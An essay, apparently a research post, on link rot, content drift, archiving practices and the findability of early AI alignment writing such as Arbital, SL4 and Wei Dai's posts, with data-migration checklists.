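The other count concerns Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's former blog, which many people in the field read. In *Archiving your own internet*, croissanthology used an AI model to compare its dead links with those on Gwern's site and reported about ten times as much link rot on Slate Star Codex. A commenter pointed out that such comparisons probably overcount dead links. Many sites now block bots to keep AI companies from copying them, so a simple checker may report a page as dead when a person could open it. The commenter's example was Tumblr, where many bloggers of that period wrote. Slate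 Star Codex probably has far more dead links than Gwern's site, because Gwern repairs his, but "ten times" is a rough figure.

### What larger studies found

The best-known recent figures come from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), for which researchers tried to reopen pages that a web crawler had seen in each year from 2013 to 2023. For links that writers chose to include, the best evidence is a study of the New York Times by John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain, described in their Columbia Journalism Review article *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) has the largest sample and started from pages that the Wayback Machine had saved.

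| Sample | Date of check | What counted as dead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million random web pages, 2013–2023 | October and November 2023 | A missing domain, or one of nine error codes | 25% dead; 38% of those from 2013 |
| Links from New York Times articles to specific outside pages, 1996 to mid-2019 | Published in 2021 | A page that was gone or unreachable | 25% dead; 43% of those from 2008, 72% of those from 1998 |
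| 27.3 million pages first saved by the Wayback Machine, 1996–2021 | June and September 2023 | No working page, even after following redirects | 65% dead |

The results differ so much mainly because the samples do. Pew also defined dead links cautiously, counting a page as alive if the server took too long to answer or returned a "not found" page with a success code. Garg and colleagues counted a link as dead if they failed to connect.

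The newspaper study is the closest match for alignment writing, because someone chose each of those links to support a sentence. Links in blog posts may die more often, since so many point to other people's blogs and personal pages. Pew found that only 11% of the links in Wikipedia's reference sections were dead, no doubt partly because volunteers and programs keep replacing them.

Much alignment research now appears in scientific preprints. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) estimates that preprints on arXiv contain 4 to 6 million links to code and data, and projects that 0.8 to 1.2 million of them will fail within three to five years. This projection applies an earlier study's failure rate to a new total, so it adds little evidence about how fast links die, but it is a reminder that the problem isn't confined to old posts.

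### A formula for link rot, and why it misleads

If a fraction *p* of the remaining links fails each year, the fraction that still works after *t* years is (1−*p*)^*t*. At 5% a year, 0.95^20 is about 0.36, so a post from 2006 with 100 links would have about 36 working links in 2026.

In *Archiving URLs*, Gwern used the same formula to estimate how many of his links would survive until 2070. He wanted the SL4 messages to last until then too. In 2011 he had about 2,200 links to sites other than Wikipedia. Each had about a one in six chance of lasting the 59 years if 3% of links died each year, which was a low estimate, and none would last if 50% did. He concluded that it was simplest to assume every link would die.

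The New York Times figures fit a constant rate quite well, with links from 2018, 2008 and 1998 all implying a loss of 5% or 6% a year. Pew's pages from 2013 imply about 4.5% a year, but at that rate only 7% of its pages from spring 2022 would have been dead by autumn 2023, and 15% were. Pages die quickly at first, and those that survive the early years tend to last.

Home pages tend to outlast pages deeper in a site. Garg and colleagues estimated a half-life of nine years for home pages and one year for deeper pages, but they used only pages that had already died, so a typical page lasts longer than that. Links to an organisation's home page are fairly safe, but most useful citations go to a specific article.

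The other studies differ on how the share of dead links changes with age. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* found that the share in the journal rose almost linearly, by about five percentage points for each year of age, and reached half after ten years. *Link Rot* (2018) found that the share on one blogger's site levelled off at about 15% for most years before 2012. The share for 2014 was much higher, at 42%, because the blogger had imported a batch of posts from elsewhere.

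The formula's bigger fault is that it assumes links fail independently. Suppose a post has 20 links and 12 go to Arbital. At 5% a year, the formula predicts that one of those 12 will fail every year or two. But all 12 work while Arbital's server runs, and all fail on the day it stops. In Pew's sample, 25% of pages were lost, and 9 of those 25 percentage points were pages whose entire domain had gone. Garg and colleagues found that 36% of the domains in their sample no longer existed. The Internet Archive gives a government example, the US Agency for International Development, whose whole web presence disappeared in early 2025.

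Gwern calculated that between 336 and 394 of his 2,200 links would survive to 2070 at the 3% rate. The range is narrow because he assumed that links fail independently. If the links pointed to 22 sites, with 100 links to each, and each site stayed up or went down as a whole, the average would be the same but the range would be about 100 to 700.

Link rot is worse than usual in alignment writing because so many of its early links go to a handful of domains. This concentration also makes repair easier, because one working redirect can restore thousands of links in an afternoon, as the LessWrong team found when it fixed the forwarding from the Agent Foundations Forum.

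### How alignment links broke

**Changes of domain.** The Singularity Institute used singinst.org, then singularity.org, then intelligence.org after it became MIRI. Some of Yudkowsky's early essays were on sysopmind.com before he moved them to yudkowsky.net. The organisation and the author were still active and the texts still existed, but links in old posts and emails worked only if somebody kept the abandoned domain and its redirects. LessWrong has had this problem too. When it changed software, a reader reported in *broken images in the sequences* that missing diagrams had made the quantum mechanics essays almost unreadable. The report's links go to lesserwrong.com, the new site's temporary address.

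Missing diagrams are easy to overlook when counting dead links because readers don't click on images. But a page loads each image from an address, which can also fail. The team replied that it was still finishing the image import, and a commenter pointed to another site that had good copies.

Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts moved to LessWrong with their comments, and the old domain redirected readers to the new copies. The redirects worked better for posts than for comments. Alexandros also found links on LessWrong that pointed to Overcoming Bias and redirected back to LessWrong. These still worked, but they would break if Hanson's site ever stopped redirecting them. Gwern treats every redirected link on his own site as one that will eventually break and replaces it with the final address, which is sensible when the author can still edit the page.

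Slate Star Codex's posts are still online, but some of what they cite is gone. "In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization" replies, quotation by quotation, to a Facebook post by someone called Andrew Cord. According to croissanthology, that post is lost, and another that might have helped explain it now gives an error. Readers can still follow Alexander's argument, but they have to trust his account of Cord's. Much of the debate around alignment took the form of replies like this.

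**Shortened links.** Google's goo.gl service turned long addresses into short ones that depended on Google's servers. In July 2024, Google announced that all goo.gl links would stop working after 25 August 2025 (Chandel and Babu, *Google URL Shortener links will no longer be available*, 2024). Three weeks before the deadline, it limited the shutdown to links that had shown no activity in late 2024 (Google, *We're updating our plans for goo.gl links*, 2025).

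Most goo.gl links that people still use should work. In August 2025 a researcher at Old Dominion University examined a 2017 paper with 26 such links to data sets and found that only one was due to stop working. But links in old, rarely read writing are more likely to fail Google's test, because they can easily go unused for a few months and still matter. A dead short link is also worse than an ordinary dead link because it doesn't show the original address, so the reader doesn't know what to look for. Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies sites before they close, lists its goo.gl project as saved. Its data may be the only way to find out where some of those links led.

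### Looking up a dead page in the Wayback Machine

The first repair to try is pasting the dead address into the Wayback Machine. A program can do this for a whole list of addresses. It sends each one with a date, gets back the address of the copy saved closest to that date, and substitutes it for the dead one.

If a program requests a page without giving a date, the Wayback Machine returns its latest copy, which may show a spammer's shop or a redesigned front page. Gwern gets the earliest copy by asking for a date in 1990, before any copies exist. His example is a dead link to a mailing-list message from September 2001, whose earliest copy is from July 2011. The earliest copy is nearly always best for a mailing-list message, which shouldn't change. A wiki page's earliest copy may predate the cited passage by years, so it is safer to ask for the date of the post that cites the page.

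The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) measures how often the Wayback Machine has copies of Pew's pages that are now dead. Of 5.4 million addresses, including links from news, government and Wikipedia pages, 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of 16% of the total, and the other 10% had no copy there. Older pages did worse, as 38% of the random pages from 2013 were dead and the Wayback Machine had copies of only about two-fifths of those.

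Links that people chose to publish are probably more likely to have archived copies. The Internet Archive collected 88,000 outside links from 2013 New York Times pages, found 40% dead, and had copies of nearly all of them. It warns that this result overstates its coverage, because the links came from pages in its own collection and its crawler tends to follow links from pages it saves. That is encouraging for alignment writing, since LessWrong and Overcoming Bias were well-known sites and the crawler probably followed many of their links too.

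All these figures count a page as saved if the server once returned it with a success code, so some of the copies will be empty layouts or login screens. Gwern found few useful copies of one Reddit forum because Reddit had marked it as adults-only and the crawler had repeatedly saved the login page instead.

The person who finds a working copy of a dead page usually needs someone else to add the new link to the post. Alexandros proposed using the Wayback Machine to identify the comments behind the broken links, finding the same comments on LessWrong and listing the corrected addresses. But he didn't want to do the work until someone with editing rights agreed to use the list. A member of the Singularity Institute's staff thanked him and invited him to email further fixes. Wikipedia avoids this problem because anyone can edit it, including with automated programs, and the project that repairs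 references on hundreds of wikis has fixed more than 30 million links. The Internet Archive has also worked with Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, on a link fixer for other websites. LessWrong could run a similar tool over its whole archive without asking thousands of former users to edit their posts.

### Can people rely on the Wayback Machine?

The Wayback Machine is the best general archive of the web, and it is still growing. *Web Archive in 2026* (2026), by Archivarix, a company that rebuilds lost sites from archived copies, reports that the collection reached one trillion pages in October 2025 and takes up more than 100,000 terabytes.

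In October 2024, a series of cyberattacks took the Internet Archive offline for days. The saved pages survived, but every link repaired by pointing it to the Wayback Machine stopped working during the outage. Using one archive for more repairs means that more links will break at once when it fails.

A slower threat to alignment writing is that the Internet Archive can't copy everything. The obstacles it lists include paywalls, login screens, pages that depend heavily on JavaScript, and sites that block crawlers. Blocking has become more common since AI companies began collecting text on a large scale, and some site owners worry that those companies will take their pages from the archive instead. Reddit, for example, decided in August 2025 to limit the Wayback Machine to little more than its home page. Copies made before a block may remain available, so blocking does the most harm to new writing.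 In Pew's data, 18% of the addresses still worked but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. If those pages disappear before they are copied, the Wayback Machine can't be used to repair links to them.

Anyone can reduce that number by using the archive's "Save Page Now" form on the pages they cite, but people forget. One reader of *Archiving your own internet*, an appeal to save web pages, was surprised to be the first to save it.

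### Gwern's local copies

Gwern used to run a program every month that followed each link on his site and listed the failures, and then he looked for replacements. By 2020 he was spending too much time on this, and the copies in public archives were often missing or poor, so he switched to saving each page before it could disappear.

When Gwern builds his site, a program checks every outside link and records the date it first sees each one. About 60 days later, it opens the page in a browser, lets the images and scripts load, and saves the result as a single file. Gwern first set the delay at 120 days but shortened it twice because pages were disappearing or going behind paywalls before they could be copied. He checks each copy himself, removes advertisements and pop-ups where necessary, and makes a new copy if the first is broken. The published page links to his copy but keeps a record of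 the original address.

By March 2023 he had copies for 14,352 links, which took up 47 gigabytes, or a little over 3 megabytes each. Storage at that scale costs almost nothing, so the main burden is his time. But he argues that finding a replacement for a dead page takes at least two or three times as long as saving it beforehand. If most links will die eventually, saving all of them is less work than replacing the dead ones.

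The method can't recover pages that were already lost, and it fails on pages that the browser can't save properly. It also raises a copyright question, since he is republishing other people's pages, though he had received only one takedown request, from a local newspaper. Partly to avoid such complaints, he tells search engines to ignore the copies, so they help readers who follow a link from his site but hardly anyone else. The copies also depend on his site staying up. An author who uses this method should save each page to the Wayback Machine as well.

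LessWrong could do this for its own posts. Checking each copy by hand would be impractical with so many authors, but even unchecked copies would be much better than none.

### The address service that Bitcoin developers built

Bitcoin's developers had a problem much like SL4's. For years their mailing list had a web archive on the Linux Foundation's servers, and people cited its messages all over the web. The developers moved the list in 2024 and made backups. That November, Bishop (2024) reported in *Broken links to the previous mailing list archive* that the foundation no longer served the old pages. According to an earlier message that another subscriber quoted, the foundation had agreed to keep them online.

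No messages were lost, but thousands of links stopped working. The developers didn't control the old domain, so Bishop set up a translation service at gnusha.org. To repair a link, an editor puts the service's address in front of the link's old address. The service looks up the old address in a mapping file and sends the reader to the same message in a current archive.

The mapping file is necessary because the two archives name messages differently. For example, one message's old address consisted of its month (June 2017) and a serial number (014472), while its new address contains the identifier that the sender's mail program gave it. No rule can convert old addresses into new ones, so Bishop wrote scripts that matched them using the archives themselves. He published the scripts so that others could regenerate the file and compare the results.

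An editor can also use the scripts to replace each old link with its final address, without using the service. Using the service means adding the same few characters to every link, which is easy to do and check, but the person checking can't see where the links will lead. Bishop also worried that whoever ran the service, or broke into it, could send readers to a false message. Final addresses show where each link leads, but someone has to check them against the mapping, and they tie each link to one archive.

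A reader who clicks on a link that nobody has edited to use the service still gets an error, unless they know about the service and add its address themselves. A redirect from the old domain would fix every link at once, so Bishop still hoped to persuade the Linux Foundation to provide one.

Something similar would work for SL4 if sl4.org disappeared, since Wei Dai has the same messages at different addresses. Somebody should make the mapping file while both copies are online, since it's easiest to check by comparing them. Andrew Poelstra, another Bitcoin developer, replied to Bishop that volunteers end up doing such work. He could imagine a rich person paying a system administrator forever, but not for the sake of old emails.

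### Links that work but lead to the wrong thing

A link checker finds dead pages but misses content drift. Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain give the example of a 2008 article that linked to a New York councilman's official page. The address now shows the district's current representative.

To measure drift, human reviewers examined 4,500 links that the study's program had marked as working. For 13% of them, and 25% of those from 2009, the page no longer had the information the journalist had cited. If 43% of links about that old are dead and a quarter of the rest have drifted, only about 43% still lead to the cited information.

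Other studies used different methods and got different figures. The Library of Congress (2013) visited the working links in a list of mostly political and news sites and found that 8% led to a different website. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) mentions a study of references in theses that found 23% dead and put drift at about 50%. Much of the difference must come from how large a change each study counted as drift. A new paragraph on a page is drift by a strict definition, but it may not matter to anyone who cites the page.

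Some content drift is deliberate. Garg and colleagues found 489 old addresses, from 82 domains, that now redirect to the music video "Never Gonna Give You Up". A link checker would report all of them as working.

In alignment writing, wiki pages are the most likely to drift. An old link to LessWrong's entry on a concept may now open a merged text that did not exist when the entry was cited. The broken comment links that Alexandros found are another kind of drift, because the reader reaches a page on the right subject and may not realise that the cited comment is missing.

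The reliable way to detect drift is to compare the live page with a copy from the time of the citation. *Perma Scoping and Addressing the Problem of Link and Reference Rot* (2014) describes a group of law librarians who began saving online legal documents in 2007 so they could make this comparison later. Someone who didn't save a copy can use the Wayback Machine's copy closest to that date. *follow the changes* (Lobo, Bounegru and Gray, 2026) describes how journalists increasingly do this when they investigate changes to a page.

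A program can do most of the comparing by measuring how much of the old text is still on the page, ignoring menus and advertisements because they change often. A person then needs to look only at the pages that have changed most. Redirects need a separate check, especially when many old addresses lead to the same page or the final address contains a word such as "paywall".

Authors can also make the comparison easy for readers. Under a proposal called Robust Links, they save a page when they cite it and attach the saved copy's address to the link, so that readers can open either version.

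## Why is writing that survived still hard to find?

Finding old alignment writing usually takes knowledge that a newcomer doesn't have. They may need to know where an author was posting in a given year, what people called an idea at the time, which page to read first, or which of several copies to trust. Searching by meaning instead of exact words helps when vocabulary has changed, but it does little for the old mailing lists, because the main public data set of alignment writing doesn't include them.

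### Wei Dai wrote in at least nine places

In 2011, a LessWrong reader complained that Wei Dai's work was scattered and named five places to look for it. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists seven, including three of the reader's five, so there are at least nine places to look.

No single search covers all the surviving archives. Google Groups can search everything-list, Kane's site covers the Extropians messages, and LessWrong has its own search. For SL4, people depend on whatever a general search engine has indexed. Dai's home page links to his LessWrong posts and has a heading for "other places I used to hang out". Readers can learn from it where to search, but not which messages are worth finding.

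Dai returned to the same subjects for years in different places. On everything-list, he started a thread called "probability and decision theory" in March 1998 and another called "a framework for multiverse decision theory" in August 2002. In August 2009 he introduced what became updateless decision theory in a LessWrong post. The same day, he wrote a LessWrong wiki entry on counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay after losing a coin toss when only people who would pay could have won. Someone who searches LessWrong will find the post and perhaps the wiki entry, and could easily think Dai's work on these subjects began in 2009.

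The timeline is the best remedy so far, but its compiler admits that it mainly lists threads Dai started, because picking out his important replies to other people would have taken much longer. His 1999 message on UDASSA was a reply, and it is listed only because somebody already knew it mattered. There may be other important replies that nobody has noticed.

In 2011 Gwern suggested that Dai paste all his emails on a topic into one web page. That would probably have helped more than any search tool, because Dai knows best which messages he still stands by.

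Searching by author is awkward even within LessWrong. A user's profile lists every wiki edit separately, so thirty small edits to one article fill thirty lines. A reader of *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* asked for a list of the pages a person had worked on, and a team member replied that no such list existed, though it was an obvious thing to want. Another reader couldn't work out the site's search operators, except perhaps the one for finding a particular user.

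Pseudonyms also make writing harder to find. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, sorted several thousand articles into five groups by subject. One of the five most prolific authors in the most theoretical group, with 44 articles, wrote as "Diffractor". A search for that person's real name would have found none of them.

### What people used to call things

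A keyword search for "misgeneralisation" will miss Arbital's page on the "context disaster". LessWrong's reading list, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, partly solves this by giving the current term in one sentence, so a searcher who finds the list can then find the page. That sentence would be more useful in the page's own summary.

The two terms aren't exact synonyms. A system can misgeneralise without getting any smarter, for example when a program trained on daylight photographs has to work at night. Arbital's page is mainly about what changes as an AI becomes more capable. A reader who treats "context disaster" as an old name for something familiar might skip the part that is hardest to find elsewhere.

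Even the name of the field has changed meaning. According to Kirchner and colleagues, "alignment problem" first meant the problem of pointing an AI in a direction, and only later came to cover the whole field. Before that, many people wrote about "Friendly AI". Dai started an SL4 thread called "'friendly' humans?" in 2003 and later wrote the LessWrong posts "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?" (2012) and "Three Approaches to 'Friendliness'" (2013). A search for titles containing "alignment" would miss all three.

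Email subject lines can be even less helpful. Dai called two of his SL4 threads "moral symmetry" and "trade or merge?", which made sense to subscribers who had followed the previous week's argument. Someone searching twenty years later has to open the messages to find out what they are about.

### Which Arbital pages should a newcomer read?

Arbital's wiki pages had no overall reading order. After the import, the LessWrong team picked about twenty pages that it found especially engaging and valuable. It paid test readers to review the choices, then settled the order using their feedback and its own taste. The team wanted to put the "Top Hits" first, as long as someone who started at the top wouldn't lack any major prerequisite.

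The published list has 38 entries in two tiers. The team describes the first 19 as a good reading experience. The other 19 are also high quality but harder or of less general interest, starting with three pages of pure mathematics. The team mentions only about twenty pages in its account of the process, so the test readers may not have reviewed the second tier.

The order mostly works. The seventh entry replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with a more exact idea, an agent that never makes a mistake you could predict, and the eighth is about whether corporations meet that standard. But "Hard problem of corrigibility" is fifth, ten places before "Corrigibility", the page on the basic idea of an AI that lets people correct it. "Advanced agent properties" appears in both tiers, at numbers 13 and 24, which looks like an oversight.

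Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or the order. The team says so plainly in a footnote, but the title includes Yudkowsky's first name, so readers could easily assume that he considers these pages the most important.

A list like this will probably also make the chosen pages better known without drawing more readers to the rest. About 30 of the 38 entries are on alignment. Kirchner and colleagues had collected 223 Arbital pages in 2022, probably most of them on alignment, so the list may omit nearly 200. Judging by the titles, it omits all of Paul Christiano's posts on AI control, though the introduction names him as one of Arbital's main writers. The team points out that readers can reach the other pages through links and through LessWrong's Concepts page, its main index of wiki pages, which has a setting that highlights the Arbital imports. But someone who has just read 38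 long pages is unlikely to look for more, and people tend to cite what they have read.

The list was still worth making, because without it most visitors would have read none of the pages. But a list can recommend some pages without hiding the others. LessWrong's index of Yudkowsky's original essay series puts the more important essays in bold and the less important ones in italics, and indents tangents. A reader in a hurry can follow the bold titles and still see what they are skipping. The index also includes essays that were left out of the 2015 ebook. It isn't complete, because only about half of Yudkowsky's essays from those years were part of a series. Still, the same approach would suit Arbital well.

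SL4 has no reading list of either kind. Gwern considered compiling a "best of SL4", sorted by subject, to spare readers the repetition that had annoyed him as a subscriber. He didn't promise to do it, and the compilation doesn't seem to exist.

### How likes order the Concepts page

The Concepts page sorts wiki pages by likes, highest first. A page's score is the highest score of any of its lenses, including the main text. In the announcement's example, Page A's main text has a score of 30 and one of its other lenses has 50, so Page A appears above Page B, which has 40.

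Ranking a page by its highest-scoring tab makes sense for Arbital's content, where the best explanation was often behind a tab. But it can confuse readers who open a highly ranked page and see a lower-scoring tab first. The Solomonoff page has this problem because its dialogue scores much higher than the text that opens first.

One reader complained that the new order made some of the site's most useful labels hard to find. The "Rationality Quotes" label was on 136 posts, but nobody had liked its page, so finding it took many clicks. The reader suggested ranking pages by (*k*+10)×(*t*+10), where *k* is the page's likes and *t* is the number of posts with that label, which would give "Rationality Quotes" a score of 10×146, or 1,460.

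A team member replied that the number of labelled posts was a consideration but shouldn't decide a page's rank. He said anyone who thought a page deserved attention, for any reason, could like it. He hadn't thought of "Rationality Quotes" as a page to promote.

He was right to resist the formula, at least for Arbital's pages. Most of them aren't labels, so they have no posts attached. Under the formula, such a page would need 136 likes to rank as high as "Rationality Quotes". Nearly all of Arbital would have ranked below the site's routine labels.

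But the team that chose the reading list also supplied many of the early likes, so a page it overlooked is at a disadvantage in both the list and the ranking by likes. Readers can correct this only by finding the page and liking it. The reader who complained also wanted to see every page in a section at once instead of repeatedly clicking "load more". That would be an improvement, because anyone who knew a page's title could then find it with the browser's search, whatever its rank.

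Many pages also had no category. The same reader offered to sort some of them but found that only administrators could do it. The team member agreed that this needed more thought.

### Too many copies

The reading list is an example of duplication. The team made it as a wiki page and then published a static copy as a post "to ensure visibility". They also put the first tier into the import announcement for people who don't like clicking links. LessWrong therefore has three copies of the first tier, and GreaterWrong displays all of them too. Most of the readers' corrections are under the post, while LessWrong's wiki version has a separate discussion. If the team improves the wiki page, somebody has to remember to update the other copies.

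A typical Arbital article on alignment may have as many as seven web addresses, one on each of these sites: arbital.com (which doesn't always load), LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, GreaterWrong's version of LessWrong, GreaterWrong's Arbital mirror, obormot.net, and the browsable GitHub copy that emmab listed in *Arbital scrape v2*. Another reader made a Kindle e-book of the alignment pages, but in January 2024 *An EPUB of Arbital's AI Alignment section* carried a notice that its host was down. Even when the file is available, a search engine is unlikely to lead anyone to a passage inside it.

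Search engines usually group near-identical pages and show only one of them. Their choice depends partly on links from other sites, and when those links are spread across several copies, each copy benefits from only some of them. The copy they show may be a 2019 scrape without later edits, comments or lenses. A site owner can add a hidden tag that marks another address as the preferred one, but each mirror's owner would have to do this separately. Adding the tag would take little work, and LessWrong's copy is now the obvious choice.

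Duplicates can hide research papers in the same way. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers built with Claude. A commenter thought it lacked papers from their former team's website. Most of them were there, but the commenter had overlooked them because the arXiv versions had almost no citations, presumably because most people cite the versions on the team's website.

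### Searching by meaning

Kirchner and colleagues built an early search tool for this literature. A user pasted in the address of an Alignment Forum post, and the tool converted the post into an embedding of 768 numbers and looked for other texts with similar embeddings. An "Explain" button used a language model to describe the similarities and differences between the two texts. In principle, such a tool could lead a reader from a new post on misgeneralisation to Arbital's "context disaster" even if the two shared no technical terms.

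In practice, age and origin affect the results. When Kirchner and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, an article's position partly reflected its date, and forum posts tended to sit apart from preprints. The project's announcement, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* (2022), lists formatting differences as one of the remaining biases. A recent paper's nearest neighbours will therefore tend to be other recent papers, even when an old wiki page covers the same problem.

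The program also read only each text's title and either its abstract or its first two to five paragraphs. It would have missed an argument halfway down a long page, and many Arbital pages are long.

More recent tools avoid that limit by searching individual passages. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains the method, called retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a collection of articles for passages relevant to the user's question, gives them to a language model to summarise, and shows the summary with links to the sources. The chatbot's makers also wrote one-sentence definitions of common jargon, which appear when readers hover over a term. These definitions could connect old and new names for the same idea with very little work.

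A passage can mislead when it is separated from its page. The Arbital page "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals" describes an objection to the orthogonality thesis in order to answer it. A program that picked out and summarized only the description might present the objection as Arbital's own view.

### What is in the Alignment Research Dataset?

The chatbot's collection grew out of one that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022. That earlier collection held more than 40,000 texts, including 28,252 LessWrong posts, 223 Arbital pages, 227 pages from LessWrong's wiki (then called the Concepts Portal) and, for comparison, 1,000 papers on quantum physics. They obtained the wiki pages through the sites' export options. Their published analysis covered only the Alignment Forum and preprints, so it left out the Arbital pages they had collected.

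Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind AISafety.info, later took over the collection and made it smaller and more selective. According to its description, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has 14,271 entries and lists Arbital as a source, but includes only selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. The description also warns that the LessWrong posts overemphasize "doom and existential risk", which matters to anyone training a model on them.

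In a file list for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the Arbital file is 3.72 megabytes, less than 1% of the total. StampyAI uploaded it by about November 2023, well before the LessWrong import. Its links must therefore lead to arbital.com, and a chatbot that cites them sends readers to the slow old site. The file may also have the earlier wording of the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky seems to have changed at about the same time.

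An early version of the program that loads the data shows what the format leaves out of Arbital. In *add loader script*, O'Connell gave every entry a title, text, web address and date. Arbital entries also had authors and an alias (the short name from the page's address), but no fields for likes, lenses, prerequisites or edit history. LessWrong entries did include scores, votes and tags.

The program also left out comments from every source. O'Connell noted that comments can be nested to any depth, and that this didn't suit Hugging Face, which hosts the data. In the comments on the 2026 database post, a maintainer wrote that the program that collects the texts still didn't fetch comments, and called this a major item on the to-do list. This is a serious gap for such material, because a chatbot that relied on the collection could explain the orthogonality thesis without having access to Geraschenko's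 objection, or to Christiano's doubts about how confident its supporters were.

The maintainer also said the Hugging Face copy was out of date and that they were the main reason for the delay. They recommended the code over the data and encouraged others to take it. Someone who wants the current text of an Arbital page should therefore get it from LessWrong.

The sources include no mailing lists, so SL4, the Extropians list, extropy-chat and everything-list are missing, as is nearly everything Dai wrote before 2009. SL4 would be fairly easy to add because its pages are plain HTML, but somebody would have to separate each author's words from the quotations.

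The newer database that Claude helped to build is no substitute. Its author began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the 3,000 or so that were clearly about AI safety. The author acknowledges that this works poorly for anything outside formal citations. The database also starts in 2020, three years after Arbital stopped. The author has since begun using StampyAI's code to add LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs.

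### Can a language model be relied on to cite old posts?

There seems to be no published test of how accurately current models recall or cite Arbital, SL4 or the other early sources. AISafety.info admits that its chatbot will sometimes make things up and advises readers to check the sources it cites, but gives no error rate and doesn't distinguish old texts from new ones.

A simple and useful test would be to take 100 passages from Arbital and 100 from Dai's copy of SL4, then ask several models who wrote each one, when and where. Running the test with and without web access would separate what the models learned in training from what they can find online. It should also include a few invented passages, to check whether a model responds that it can't identify them.

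Language models would probably recall Arbital better than SL4, because they tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data. The duplicates that cause trouble for search engines may therefore help. Yudkowsky's page on orthogonality has been copied and quoted many times, while an ordinary SL4 message may have only two copies and no quotations. A model with web access can open a page and check, but it still has to find the page first.

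Summarising and labelling seems a more promising use of these models. For the 2026 database, Claude summarised and labelled every paper briefly enough that a model could read all the results and choose which papers to open. A model could do the same for every SL4 message and Arbital page, using labels that include both the old term and the current one. A search for "misgeneralisation" would then find writing about the "context disaster", and a search for Dai could cover every mailing list at once.

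The summaries would need links to the originals, because a model describing a 2002 message in today's vocabulary could easily credit its author with a distinction nobody had made yet.

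## What should a closing site hand over, and to whom?

A closing site should hand over its database, its images, a table of old and new addresses, a licence, its domain name and a static copy. An active site on a related subject is the best place for people to read the content, but at least two other people or organisations should have copies that don't depend on that site. The early alignment sites mostly fell short of this. MIRI received Arbital's software and rights without a programmer, and nobody sent Wei Dai the mbox file of SL4. The Agent Foundations Forum came closest, because its owner and its new host planned the move together while the old site was still running.

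### The six items

| Item | What it should include | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Database export | Every page, revision, comment, author and date | Losing whatever visitors couldn't see, such as the edit history |
| Images and attachments | The files themselves, under their original names | Diagrams that vanish when the old server stops |
| Address table | Each old address, including those of comments, beside its new one | Citations that no longer lead to a text that survived |
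| Licence | Written permission to copy, convert and republish | Volunteers who have a copy but don't dare to publish it |
| Control of the domain | The registrar account, with renewal paid years ahead | Redirects that nobody can set up, or a stranger buying the name |
| Static copy | Plain web pages that open without the old software | An export that nobody can read because its program is gone |

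The database copies that LessWrong received from its old host in 2017 contained private messages and email addresses as well as comments. A closing site should therefore make two exports, a complete one for a single trusted custodian and a public one for anyone who wants it. Its own staff should separate the private data from the public, since they know which fields are private. After they leave, the next owner may find this as hard as Arbital's owners apparently did.

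Licensing is difficult because a site seldom owns what its users wrote. An earlier version of LessWrong's terms of use left copyright with the authors but gave MIRI permanent permission to use their writing for the site's normal purposes, including making backups and transferring the site to a third party. A new owner therefore wouldn't have to find thousands of authors first. This permission doesn't obviously cover a volunteer who publishes a separate copy. One reader suggested a Creative Commons licence, which would allow such copies, but a team member replied that people had more than once hesitated to post because they feared losing their rights and other chances to publish.

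Mailing lists often have no terms. In *Archive of internet-history email (and others)*, a subscriber to a list on the internet's history asked in 2025 who owned its messages, including any that contained a long chain of other people's. The people running a closing list can't settle this for everyone, but they can ask its most important authors for a licence while their addresses still work.

The static copy takes the least work to produce and can sometimes replace two of the other items. Willison's *Removing MediaWiki from SPA* links to Anna Shipman's account of retiring an old wiki. She saved its pages with wget, then set rules on the web server so that the old addresses opened the saved pages. She didn't have to import anything, and with control of the domain, nobody's links had to change. This approach would suit the old LessWrong wiki well.

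### Testing the move of a 600-page site

If a site of 600 pages, about the size of the old LessWrong wiki, moves to a new host, its old server should stay on until the new one has passed four checks.

Counting is the first check because it takes only minutes. The export has 600 pages and the new site has 597. Comparing the two lists of page numbers shows that the import skipped two pages with blank titles and merged two different pages called "Trust". Comments, images and authors are worth comparing too, since the page totals can match even when half the comments are missing.

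Next, a program requests all 600 old addresses, which takes ten minutes at one per second. It must compare the title of each page it reaches with the title in the export, because a server can report success while showing the front page. If 588 titles match and the other 12 all contain an apostrophe, one change to the redirect rule will probably fix them.

A person then compares 60 randomly chosen pages with the originals, checking the formulas, links, authors and dates. The sample must come from the old site's list of pages, because a sample from the new site would miss any pages that failed to transfer.

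If a fraction *p* of all pages is faulty, the chance that 60 random pages are all sound is about (1−*p*)^60, which is 0.046 at *p* = 0.05. After a clean sample, the checker can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 5%, but that still allows for more than 20 faulty pages out of 600. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a clean sample of about 235 pages. At five minutes a page, that is about 20 hours of work instead of five.

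A random sample can easily miss faults that affect only one kind of page. If 40 of the 600 pages contain formulas, the sample will include about four of them. If the import broke half of those 40, the sample still has a 12% chance of including none of the broken pages. Checking all 40 separately is better, as is checking every page of any other unusual type, such as those with tables or polls.

The last check needs somebody who used to write for the site. She looks for her own work and can't find a tutorial she remembers. It was a PDF attached to a page, and the export left out attachments. The counts couldn't have revealed this, because they compared the new site with an export that had the same gap.

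### Is it safe to keep so much on LessWrong?

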